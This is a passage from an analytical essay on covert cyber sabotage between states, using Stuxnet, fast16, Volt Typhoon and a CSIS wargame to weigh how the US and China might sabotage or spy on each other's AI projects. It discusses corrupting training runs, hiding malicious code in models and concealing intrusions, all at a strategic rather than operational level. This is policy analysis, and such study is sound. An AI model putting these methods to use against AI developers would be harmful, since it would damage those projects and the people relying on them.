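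A later version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed, as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) describe in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* The motors' normal frequency was 1,064 hertz. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet commanded them to speed up towards 1,410 hertz, at which the aluminium rotors would probably fly apart. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow down towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then return to normal. After another 27 days, the cycle began again. The code also shut off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

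International inspectors' reports show what happened in the section that suffered most, which contained 18 groups of 164 centrifuges.

| Date | Groups enriching uranium | Groups not enriching |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 12, including 11 that Iran had disconnected |

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had nearly 8,700 installed. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. Poor manufacturing might also have caused the failures, but it would not explain why the machines ran for so long first. Iran's centrifuges already broke at a rate of up to 10% a year, or nearly 900 machines across the whole plant, so Stuxnet may have added about a year's normal breakage within a few months.

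Analysts infer that Stuxnet caused only a modest delay. Six groups of centrifuges were still out of action in August 2010, at least six months after the breakage, but the plant as a whole produced low-enriched uranium faster after the breakage than before. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, stressed that Iran's production remained steady. In a February 2011 report quoted by the Iran Times, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that United Nations cameras filmed workers hauling away crates of broken equipment and that hundreds of replacements soon arrived.

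Production figures may understate the harm, because Iran could not build centrifuges indefinitely. Albright's institute estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of them. It had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 in routine operation, which left enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Replacing 1,000 more would have used a fifth to a half of that reserve. An AI developer that could not replace its advanced chips would be similarly vulnerable, though cyber sabotage would more often spoil a training run and leave the chips intact.

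### Exposure and Iran's response

Stuxnet escaped detection for about three years. It was discovered in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. Zero Day explains that it kept doing some harm even then, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment.

Iran's leaders played down the attack. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said software had created problems for a limited number of centrifuges. The head of Iran's nuclear agency insisted his staff had caught the virus before it could do any harm. This fits Rovner's expectation that victims will often tolerate covert action. A government that denies serious damage also faces less pressure to retaliate.

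Iran may still have retaliated. Poznansky describes a 2012 Iranian cyberattack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Many observers believe it was partly a response to Stuxnet, but Iran has never admitted responsibility, and Saudi Arabia was its rival regardless of Stuxnet. If the attack was a response, Iran chose a US partner that was easier to hurt than either country that had attacked it. A state that discovered sabotage of its AI project might likewise attack a chip factory or cloud company in a country allied with the saboteur.

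### Fast16

*fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, analyses another sabotage tool from the same period, whose code dates from 2005. The tool altered certain programs as a computer loaded them, so that their high-precision calculations contained small but systematic errors. It could also spread across a facility's network, so an engineer who checked a result on another computer would probably get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne found likely targets among engineering programs but could not say exactly what the attackers had wanted to spoil.

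Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that two of the targeted programs were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. According to Zero Day, it waited until the simulated uranium core was close to a nuclear chain reaction, then replaced the real data with lower figures. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, said that a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably have looked normal to the engineers but would have made them think their design had failed. He thinks the evidence points to Iran as the target, though he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria.

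SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, while Zero Day considers the two contemporary. Zero Day's dating seems better, because Stuxnet's developers had registered internet addresses for controlling it by November 2005. A five-year gap makes sense only if it is measured to Stuxnet's discovery.

A leaked NSA tool contained an instruction for American hackers to carry on if they came across fast16, which suggests that someone had used fast16 in real operations. Nobody has shown how much delay it caused.

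Fast16 is a closer model than Stuxnet for corrupting an AI training run, because it gave researchers bad results without breaking equipment. It also shows how much inside knowledge such sabotage can take. The code worked with eight to ten versions of LS-DYNA, and its developers seem to have added support for them as the engineers switched from one to another. The developers were probably receiving regular intelligence from inside the programme. Albright expects that the sabotage wasted time and lowered morale. It could not have worked as coercion while it stayed hidden.

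Not everyone considers fast16 an intelligence operation. *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, calls it a full-fledged military operation. If Chinese officials share that view, they might react more angrily to similar code in an AI laboratory than Rovner's thesis implies.

The SentinelOne researchers had failed for years to decipher fast16 and succeeded only with help from AI. Better AI tools may uncover other old operations, so some victims that appear to tolerate attacks may not know yet that they were attacked.

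### From sabotage to air strikes

Covert action against Iran continued after Stuxnet. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists, and in April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz. In Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (2021), Albright explained that centrifuges need to slow down gradually, so a sudden loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some of them. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. The sabotage seems to have made Iran speed up the work that worried its enemies.

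In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme from the air, and the United States then bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites. The wider war of 2026 began eight months later.

Sabotage arguably contained the conflict for years. Some fifteen years passed between the damage at Natanz and the first of these air campaigns, and Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. This fits Kostyuk and Gartzke's view of the sabotage as a substitute for air strikes. The sabotage may also have given diplomacy time to work, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 agreement. But as Poznansky points out, it is unclear whether Stuxnet helped persuade Iran to negotiate or Iran negotiated in spite of it. Economic sanctions are at least as plausible an explanation.

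Overall, the sabotage seems to have postponed an attack rather than prevented one, and it probably accounts for only a small part of the delay. The loss of several months' work in 2010 cannot explain why Israel and the United States held off attacking until 2025. The 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018, and fear of a regional war probably explain more. The sabotage also left the underlying dispute unresolved, since Iran still wanted to enrich uranium and its enemies still considered this intolerable.

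None of this suggests that Stuxnet caused the air strikes. Fighting in 2024 had weakened Iran's allies and air defences, which made an attack less dangerous, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither condition applies to China or the United States. The case therefore supports Rovner's view that cyber sabotage seldom leads to war by itself. It is less reassuring about disputes in which a government fears that its rival is about to cross a decisive threshold, because that government may not settle for an open-ended contest.

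### Predictions for AI projects

If AI projects become part of the intelligence contest Rovner describes, the United States and China will constantly try to steal each other's models and research, and may sometimes sabotage a training run. Each will complain, improve its defences and do much the same in return. Neither will frighten the other into abandoning its AI projects, just as Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

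Sabotage may prove less common than this suggests. Rovner's examples from 2019 all involve regional powers, and he suggests that the risks had kept the great powers from going beyond preparation. If states are equally cautious about AI, there will be plenty of espionage but little sabotage. But a state that refrains from sabotage because it fears the consequences has been deterred, so deterrence may matter more between great powers than Rovner allows.

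Neither government would have a clear idea of how well it was doing. A saboteur might see a rival's new model arrive late and not know whether its own hackers or an ordinary engineering problem had caused the delay. If it overestimated the damage, it might relax too soon. If it underestimated the damage, it might decide that covert methods had failed and consider something more violent.

Tolerance would also depend on people outside government. In the roundtable, Nina Kollars argues that states are not the main players in cyberspace. Private researchers did much to expose both Stuxnet and fast16, and an AI company or security firm could publish evidence of sabotage that its government would rather keep secret. Leaders who were willing to accept the loss in secret might then feel they had to respond.

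Informal rules against methods such as kidnapping and torture could make the contest safer, but Rovner describes them as understandings that intelligence services reach over a long period of competition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage that could include extorting engineers, and a government might well treat that as a breach of the rules. If AI progress became as fast as they fear, each side might have only months to learn what the other would accept.

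In *Why Restraint in the Real World Encourages Digital Espionage*, Rovner (2021) does not expect states to tolerate intrusions in every crisis as they usually do. He shares the Lonergans' worry about intrusions into nuclear command networks, especially in a deep crisis. An intrusion into a purely civilian AI project could cause similar alarm if the government believed the country's future depended on finishing the project and could not tell whether the intruder meant to copy the model or destroy it.

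## The cybersecurity dilemma: when spying looks like preparation for attack

A government that finds a foreign intruder in an important network often cannot tell whether it has caught a spy or a saboteur. If it mistakes spying for sabotage during a crisis, it could start a fight that neither side wanted. Brinkmanship relies on this kind of uncontrolled danger, but spying comes with no demand that the other side could meet.

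### Buchanan's argument

Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem, the security dilemma, since the 1950s. A state that feels insecure builds up its forces. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the new forces are only for defence, so it does the same, and both may end up less safe. In the 1970s, Robert Jervis argued that this spiral is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

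Buchanan (2017) applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that a state that wants to be able to disable a rival's network in a future war has to break in during peacetime, because sabotage takes so much preparation inside the target. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, an online summary of the book, adds that completing one stage of an operation does little to speed up the next, which is another reason to start early.

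A state that only wants to protect itself also has reasons to break into a rival's network. There it can learn which tools the rival's hackers use and whether they have already got into its own systems. After Russian hackers copied files from American government networks in 1998 and 1999, for example, the United States hacked into Russian computers to find out more.

The victim has to guess whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and a spy can later become a saboteur without any sign of the change. The hackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine may have started out as spies. Buchanan concludes that a state that finds an intruder will tend to fear an attack, and may respond in ways that frighten the intruder's government.

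American officials have reacted like this at least twice. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers got into military logistics and communications networks. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to strike, but the culprits were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The Russian spying that began the same year led the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, to tell Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States did not use force in response to either intrusion.

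Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) debated the book with Buchanan in *Roundtable 10-6*. One reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, objected that states usually break into networks for some wider military, political or economic advantage, and rarely just to protect their own networks. This is a fair correction, but it makes the problem larger, because it means states have many more reasons to intrude. Slayton also pointed out that the risk of losing hidden access grows with time. The intruder may therefore want to use that access soon, and a victim who knows this has less time to work out what is going on.

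### Why the usual remedies work badly

Geography can ease an ordinary security dilemma, since an island state worries less about its neighbour's army. It gives computer networks little protection, and many officials believe attackers have the upper hand. Slayton thinks this belief is too simple, because an isolated network in a hostile country is much harder to get into than one connected to the internet. Buchanan agrees that the balance between attack and defence varies from case to case, but answers that the dilemma depends on what officials believe, even if they are mistaken.

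States can also reassure each other by choosing military tools that are useful only for defence, such as fortresses. But a foothold that a state uses to watch a rival's hackers might also let it wipe their computers.

Arms control is harder to apply to cyber intrusions than to missiles. Inspectors can count missiles without making them useless, but a state that showed its rival which networks it had entered would soon lose access to them. A promise not to misuse that access is hard to believe because the state could break it within minutes. States also have not agreed on what counts as normal behaviour in cyberspace, so an intrusion that one government considers routine may shock another.

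Buchanan still thinks states can reduce the danger by improving basic defences, building trust with their main rivals and giving something up to show good faith. A government could, for example, tell software makers about zero-days that it might have used itself. This is more convincing than a promise because the government gives up a real weapon, but rivals would learn little about the hidden access it already had.

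### A discovered intrusion in a US-China crisis

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines how this problem could turn a political crisis between the United States and China into a war. In its scenario, one state breaks into one of the other's important networks months or years before a crisis begins, perhaps after two military aircraft collide. Both governments then search their networks harder because they expect spying and attacks, so they are more likely to find intruders who broke in before the crisis.

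Investigators may find clues to the intruder's purpose, such as a recent break-in or extra communication with the planted code, but an ordinary spy could leave the same traces. The intruder's government can do little to reassure them, because it may lose its access if it admits the intrusion, and a state preparing to attack would also claim that it was only spying.

What happens next depends on how serious the threat looks and on what else the leaders want.

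| Path | How the victim sees the intrusion | Other pressures | Does the victim use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | Not needed | Yes |
| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | Favour force | Yes |
| Bluster | Not a serious threat | Not needed | No |
| Countervailing pressures | A serious threat | Favour restraint | No |

Buchanan and Cunningham use "force" to mean either a military strike or a cyberattack. They suggest four reasons why a victim might take the path of inadvertent escalation. It may want to use its weapons before the intruder can disable them. It may take the intrusion as proof of hostile plans, because the crisis has already made it suspicious. Its leaders may be angry, and anger tends to make people accept more risk, whereas fear can make them more willing to negotiate. Finally, senior officials may be alarmed by something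 that their own hackers consider routine, and those hackers may not be there to advise them.

Washington knew about the danger and later became more relaxed about it. The 2012 directive on cyber operations, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for any operation, whether spying or attack, that was likely to have significant consequences. After President Trump loosened the rules in 2018, a former deputy head of Cyber Command said that changes in the law had also made it easier to prepare attacks on rival powers. Cyber Command was confident that it could manage the risk of escalation.

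Chinese military writers knew that spying and attack look alike, but Buchanan and Cunningham found little sign that these writers worried about the consequences. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science, calls the principles behind cyber surveillance and cyberattack "essentially identical" and says one can become the other at the press of a key. Yet it also says cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to start a crisis or a war, and does not explain how both can be true. Xi Jinping expressed more concern in 2016, warning that an intruder could stay hidden for years and that China did not know "whether it was an enemy or a friend".

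These sources are old and incomplete, and officials may not mention a danger because they have studied it and decided it is small. Buchanan and Cunningham think inattention is more likely. If they are right, Beijing is more likely both to misread an American intrusion and to overlook how its own intrusions appear in Washington. In 2020 the two governments had a general defence hotline and another for cybercrime, but none for a military cyber crisis. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in 2026 would not obviously fill the gap.

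Buchanan and Cunningham think inadvertent escalation is a risk that governments should not dismiss, but they do not claim that it is likely. They accept that their evidence could also fit the view that leaders would treat an intrusion as unimportant. They also suspect that China held back in the past partly because it would have lost a war with the United States. That reason weakens as China's armed forces catch up.

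### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021, including on Guam, a US territory with important military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024, US agencies had high confidence that it was prepositioning for disruption. They explained in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that its choice of targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. The next month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) warned in a fact sheet of disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict".

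The targets mattered so much because the group mostly used administrative tools already on the networks, which reveal less about an intruder's purpose than custom malware does. A water company holds few secrets a foreign government would want. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, says that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder plans disruption, but concludes that disruption was the only plausible goal in this case.

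Volt Typhoon is therefore better evidence of how a state responds when it is fairly sure it has found preparations for an attack than of Buchanan's dilemma, in which a state may mistake a spy for an attacker. Washington responded without military force. It published warnings and, in early 2024, disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group had been using. In August 2026 it disrupted another Chinese operation against infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

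This restraint did not stop the intrusions. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the group has hidden its route into American networks behind chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The group can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Researchers at Lumen have notified hundreds of victims. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities. The chains only help the hackers reach their targets, so losing a foothold inside a power company may still be a major setback. But the United States can hardly assume that it has found every foothold, and a search during a crisis over Taiwan would probably find more.

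Dormant access to a water system is also a credible threat. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) attributes a wave of attacks to Iran-backed hackers and reports that attacks in that wave hit water utilities in at least 12 US states in July 2026. In several states, operators reportedly lost control of equipment, and water pressure fell.

### Whether China was sending a signal

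In December 2024, American and Chinese officials met secretly in Geneva. The Chinese side linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to growing US support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025). The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Americans were startled because China had previously blamed criminals or accused the United States of making things up. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, thought an official would probably acknowledge the intrusions only on instructions from the top of Xi's government (WLS-AM, *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US*, 2025).

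If Cary is right, the remark was probably a deliberate attempt at deterrence. The United States had already found some of China's access and disclosed it publicly, so the threat was believable without China revealing anything. China only had to hint at when it might use the access that remained.

But China probably did not begin the campaign to send this message. Volt Typhoon had spent more than three years trying to stay hidden, which a state that wants to frighten its rival has no reason to do. It seems more likely that China wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a war, and made some diplomatic use of the access after it was exposed. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), think China wants both leverage in peacetime and disruption in war.

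The hint was weak coercion because it left unclear which American policy had to change and what China would do if it did. It was not really brinkmanship either, because China would still decide whether to turn off the water. But the access might create a shared risk if American leaders found it in a crisis and struck first. That risk could make both governments more careful, but only if both knew about it. The Chinese writings that Buchanan and Cunningham studied suggest that Beijing may not be aware of it.

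### The Red Kraken exercise

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the think tank ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two congressional committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China's armed forces were effectively quarantining Taiwan, and US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need.

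Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI systems that help run them. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The American players spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated its attacks. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, then also attacked logistics software and computer service companies. In the last round it attacked undefended AI software, corrupting the data that planners used to schedule cargo.

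CSIS concludes that Beijing could combine hidden access, selective disruption and false data to slow an American deployment while keeping its intentions unclear. CSIS calls this a theory of cyber coercion, but most of the benefit in the game came from delay, which does not require Washington to change its mind. The agent's choices are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, because CSIS trained it on past hacking, gave it a game about hacking and rewarded it for concentrating its tokens wherever the defence was thin.

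The exercise began with the situation that worries Buchanan and Cunningham, in which a state discovers preparations for a cyberattack during a crisis. The American players responded by allocating defences, so the game did not test whether they would retaliate. But CSIS notes that even a brief port closure could occupy senior leaders as they tried to decide whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. It recommends that future exercises include the risk of escalation.

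### An intruder in an AI laboratory

The purpose of an intrusion is harder to infer at an AI laboratory than at a water company. Any rival would want the laboratory's secrets, and a spy looking for them would want to get into many of the same systems as a saboteur.

Suppose American intelligence wants to know whether a Chinese laboratory is close to building a model that can do AI research without human help. Its hackers take over an engineer's account to read the test results, under orders to change nothing. For several months they report that the model is at least a year away, which reassures Washington.

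Then American and Chinese aircraft collide near Taiwan. Beijing tells its most important laboratories to search for intruders, and the laboratory's security team finds the stolen account. The hackers used it only to read test results, but they could also have used it to alter the training code. The investigators cannot see the hackers' orders, and the laboratory's logs may be incomplete.

Some invented numbers show why the timing matters. Suppose a saboteur would have this kind of account 90% of the time and a spy 60% of the time. If Beijing had previously put the chance that any American intruder was a saboteur at 10%, finding the account would raise its estimate to only about 14%. If the crisis had already raised the starting figure to 30%, the new estimate would be about 39%. Here the crisis changes Beijing's judgement much more than the technical evidence does.

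Beijing's response depends on how much it could lose. Suppose it would lose 200 if the sabotage succeeded, and could prevent this by disabling the American hackers' own systems. Doing so would bring a loss of 50, mostly because it might lead to war. Beijing would then do better to respond if it thought the chance of sabotage was above 50/200, or 25%. It would hold back in normal times, when it puts the chance at 14%, but respond in the crisis, when it puts the chance at 39%. If the project were worth only half as much, the threshold would rise to 50% and Beijing would hold back in both cases.

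Beijing would first close the account and might stop there. But it would not know whether the Americans had other ways in, or whether they had already tampered with the model. Its engineers might have to halt training for weeks to check. An operation meant only to observe the project would then have delayed it, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that the delay was intended.

Closing the account would also alarm Washington, which had stayed calm because it could see that the project was going slowly. Having lost that access, American officials might wonder whether Beijing had expelled their hackers to hide a breakthrough. Each government would be more afraid of the other, although neither had sabotaged anything.

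### Why a sabotage regime would produce such discoveries

Under MAIM, spying on a rival's AI project can both reassure a state and show where the project is vulnerable. A government that found a spy in its laboratory would know that the spy's reports could prevent an attack or help plan one.

A laboratory that finds foreign hackers today can reasonably guess that they came to steal something. If both governments had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, every intruder would look more like a saboteur. In the example above, such announcements would raise Beijing's starting estimate even before a crisis began.

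States would also spy hardest when discovery was most dangerous. A government wants more information when its rival's project seems to be speeding up or relations are getting worse, which is also when the rival guards the project more carefully. Suppose a state has five independent footholds in a rival's laboratories, each with a 5% chance of discovery in an ordinary month. The rival has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of them that month. If a crisis raises each foothold's chance of discovery to 20%, the chance that the rival finds at least one rises to about 67%.

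States could avoid some of this danger by getting reassurance in other ways. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help, because the host state would not mistake an invited inspector for a saboteur. Satellite images and electricity use can also reveal something about a data centre without giving anyone access to the training code. None of these methods would reliably show how capable a secret model was, so both states would probably keep some hackers in each other's networks.

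### The sceptics' reply

Governments often find foreign intruders in their networks, and the record between rival states suggests they rarely respond with force. In the 2018 roundtable, Jon Lindsay argued that Buchanan had shown how hacking could lead to war but not why it was likely to. Buchanan conceded that no cyberattack had yet led to a military strike (overlooking the American drone campaign against Islamic State's hackers), but worried that leaders would be less restrained in a crisis.

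Lindsay also argued that an intruder usually does better to keep spying than to risk its access on an attack that might fail, which suggests that most intruders that victims discover are spies. Interface likewise says that intrusions into research institutions usually serve political espionage or the collection of technical intelligence. In most years, an AI laboratory that found a rival's spy would probably not mistake it for an attacker, but the mistake would be more likely if the laboratory was about to finish something that the rival had promised to stop.

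High stakes do not always make leaders more aggressive. Lindsay suggests that a state that discovers how deeply a rival has penetrated its military networks may realise it would lose a war and make concessions instead. By contrast, a government that finds an intruder in an AI laboratory learns little about who would win a war. But it has some reason to believe that its lead in AI may be less secure than it thought, which could make it hurry.

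Hidden damage is also harder to rule out in an AI laboratory than at a port. Port managers can usually see whether the cranes are working, but a corrupted model might pass its tests and fail months later. The laboratory can reduce the fear of such damage by keeping protected copies of its data and of earlier versions of the model, so that it can restore a version from before the break-in. A government that knew it would lose only two weeks' work would have much less reason to attack in response.

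Even a government that feared a stolen account was preparation for an attack would have strong reasons not to start a war with another nuclear power over it. Ordering its own hackers to disrupt the rival's laboratories would be much easier. The United States and China could therefore begin sabotaging each other's AI projects because one of them had mistaken spying for preparation for sabotage.

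## Whether sabotage of an AI project can be both hidden and coercive

A government might sabotage a rival's AI project to slow it down or to pressure the rival into stopping it. Secrecy helps the attacker slow the project, but the rival's leaders cannot give in to pressure they do not know about. If the attacker lets them recognise the sabotage, they may give in, but they may also retaliate, and they will try to shut the attacker out of their systems.

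### How much the target has to know

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to MAIM's critics, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety deny that MAIM depends on attribution. They argue that developers who expect someone to sabotage a dangerous project may avoid starting it, whoever the saboteur would be. This is reasonable, since watchful neighbours can deter a burglar who doesn't know which of them would call the police.

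The claim that sabotage can be both hidden and coercive is less convincing once the sabotage has begun, because the target then has to learn that the damage is deliberate and what would make it stop. For the sabotage to work as brinkmanship, the target also has to see the danger fall after it complies.

Suppose that one large training run in five disappoints its developer for ordinary reasons, and that sabotage raises this to one in two. The developer suspects sabotage and drops the research that its rival objects to, and its next two runs go well. If it initially thought the sabotage was equally likely to stop or continue, it would now be about 72% sure that the sabotage had stopped. It would have made a large concession and still be unsure whether it had worked, after two large runs that could take many months.

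Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage "act as a message that a line has been crossed." Sabotage can send that message only if the target recognises it as sabotage. A state could quietly damage one project to gain time and openly damage another as a warning, but it could hardly expect the same attack to do both.

### Between secret and public

Sabotage can be hidden from the public but obvious to the rival's leaders. This might suit coercion well, since leaders who give way in private do not have to look weak.

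A government could, for example, ruin a training run and then tell the rival's leaders through a confidential channel what it had done and what it wanted. Anyone can claim credit for a failure, so the government would have to mention details that only the saboteur could know, and those details would help investigators find its access to the project's systems. The leaders would have to tell the company that owned the project, because its engineers would have to repair the damage. If someone then leaked the story, the leaders would face public anger about the attack and their silence.

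The threat might work even if the saboteur had done nothing. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could hide malicious code in an American model or merely claim to have done so, and either might stop Washington from trusting the model with military work. The claim would be hard to disprove but also hard to bargain with. If Washington gave in, Beijing would have to persuade it that the model was now safe, and Washington might prefer to train a new one.

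The attacker could instead rely on a pattern that both governments understood but did not acknowledge. It might publicly warn against a certain line of research, after which laboratories pursuing that research would suffer an unusual number of failures. The target could then change course without admitting that it had been coerced. But a pattern takes several attacks to establish, and each gives investigators more evidence. The warning would also make the attacker a suspect whenever something went wrong by chance. In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiments, deniable attacks made military cadets more inclined to escalate, but by milder means, which suggests that a long series of small retaliations is more likely than a concession.

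Finally, an attacker could reveal that it had access to a project without damaging anything. This is probably the easiest act to forgive. But the victim would close that route, so the threat would depend on whether the attacker had others. China's hint in Geneva about Volt Typhoon was similar, except that the United States had already found some of the access.

| | What the rival's leaders learn | What the attacker gives up | Main danger |
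|---|---|---|---|
| Secret damage | Nothing, if the secrecy holds | Little | They discover it at a tense moment |
| Damage disclosed in private | Who did it and what they want | Its access and its deniability | Someone leaks the story |
| Deniable damage after a public warning | Probably who did it and why | Some secrecy with each attack | They blame the attacker for ordinary failures |
| Revealed access without damage | That the attacker could do harm | One route into the network | They mistake it for the start of an attack |

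All the methods that send a message depend on both governments being able to manage what happens next. A government can give orders at a uranium plant, but it may have to persuade the company running an AI project.

### What is different about AI projects

Iran's government ran Natanz, so it could decide how much to admit and whether to stop. In the United States, private companies decide which models to train. A foreign government that wants them to stop has to frighten Washington into restraining them, or frighten the companies directly. Delaney expects Washington to take more control of AI if China starts attacking AI projects. Sabotage might therefore turn several commercial projects into a single national one, with better security and more political support.

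In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis suggests that a government might also let its companies press ahead, for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants states to stop well short of superintelligence.

AI developers can also undo much of the damage. As Abecassis notes, they measure a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice a problem long before training ends, and they can return to an earlier saved version. If a developer discovers that its last 40 days of training are worthless and spends ten days finding out why, it loses about 50 days. If it notices after two days, it may lose less than two weeks. The delay is longest when nobody notices the damage, but a saboteur can't use unnoticed damage to send the developer a message.

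A developer can store copies of a finished model's weights in several places, which makes the model very hard to destroy. A rival can make a copy too. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay on MAIM, Delaney and Peter Wildeford of IAPS think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one, which would help it stay competitive without attacking anything. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. Theft may not be enough for China, though, because it has fewer advanced chips to run a stolen model on.

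Outsiders can also tell much less about how close an AI project is to its goal. Inspectors at Natanz could count centrifuges and measure uranium. AI developers often cannot predict how well their next model will perform a particular task, and a finished model may improve as engineers find better ways to use it. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. A saboteur might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one, and the target might not understand which part of its work had caused the alarm.

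A delay matters more when the rivals are close. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Delaying the leader by three months would halve a lead of that size without changing anyone's mind, but it would hardly help a state three years behind.

Growth in computing power also limits how long the damage lasts. If a developer doubles its computing power every six months and an attack permanently destroys half of it, the developer returns to its earlier level in six months. If it loses 90%, recovery takes about 20 months. This assumes it can keep buying chips and building data centres at the planned rate, which might be difficult during a serious conflict. Cyber sabotage usually leaves the chips intact, so most of the delays it causes would be shorter.

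### Whether the prospect of delay would deter anyone

Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces a state that its attempt will fail, for example by threatening to ruin a training run. Punishment convinces it that even success would leave it worse off, for example by threatening to attack power stations or other assets across the country.

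In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised an objection to the threat of denial. They argued that a state that halts its AI project loses essentially what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose that a successful AI project is worth 10 to its owner, who loses nothing by stopping. If sabotage would only waste the 2 already spent, the risk-threshold formula from brinkmanship theory implies that the owner should continue unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 10/12, or 83%. If the owner instead risked a disaster with a loss of 90, the threshold would be 10%. A state that threatens only to ruin a project therefore has to be very good at sabotage, because it can't rely, as brinkmanship does, on a small chance of something much worse.

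Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them, so the threat of it is weak against a government that thinks world dominance is at stake. To frighten such a government, a rival would probably have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to get out of control. He allows that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of wasting a huge investment might deter them even if the gamble looked good on average.

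Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. Rivals could also reserve their threats for the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so steer the state towards safer ones.

The idea of steering a rival is stronger than the example above suggests, because the owner there had to choose between its project and nothing. Suppose instead that it can give up the recursion and still gain 7 of the 10 by a slower route. It should then take the slower route if the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%, rather than the earlier 83%, and even a fairly unreliable saboteur could exceed 25%.

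But the steering works only if the saboteur leaves the slower route alone and the target believes it will. If ordinary training runs keep failing for unexplained reasons, the target may conclude that both routes are under attack and choose the faster one. A state that wants to steer its rival therefore has good reason to limit its secret sabotage, or at least to make clear which work it will not attack.

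Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate will confirm its "belligerent intentions", and that others could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". This inference seems too quick, because a company may improve its security for fear of thieves, and a government that treats better security as proof of aggression will often be wrong.

### Whether sabotage would itself be deterred

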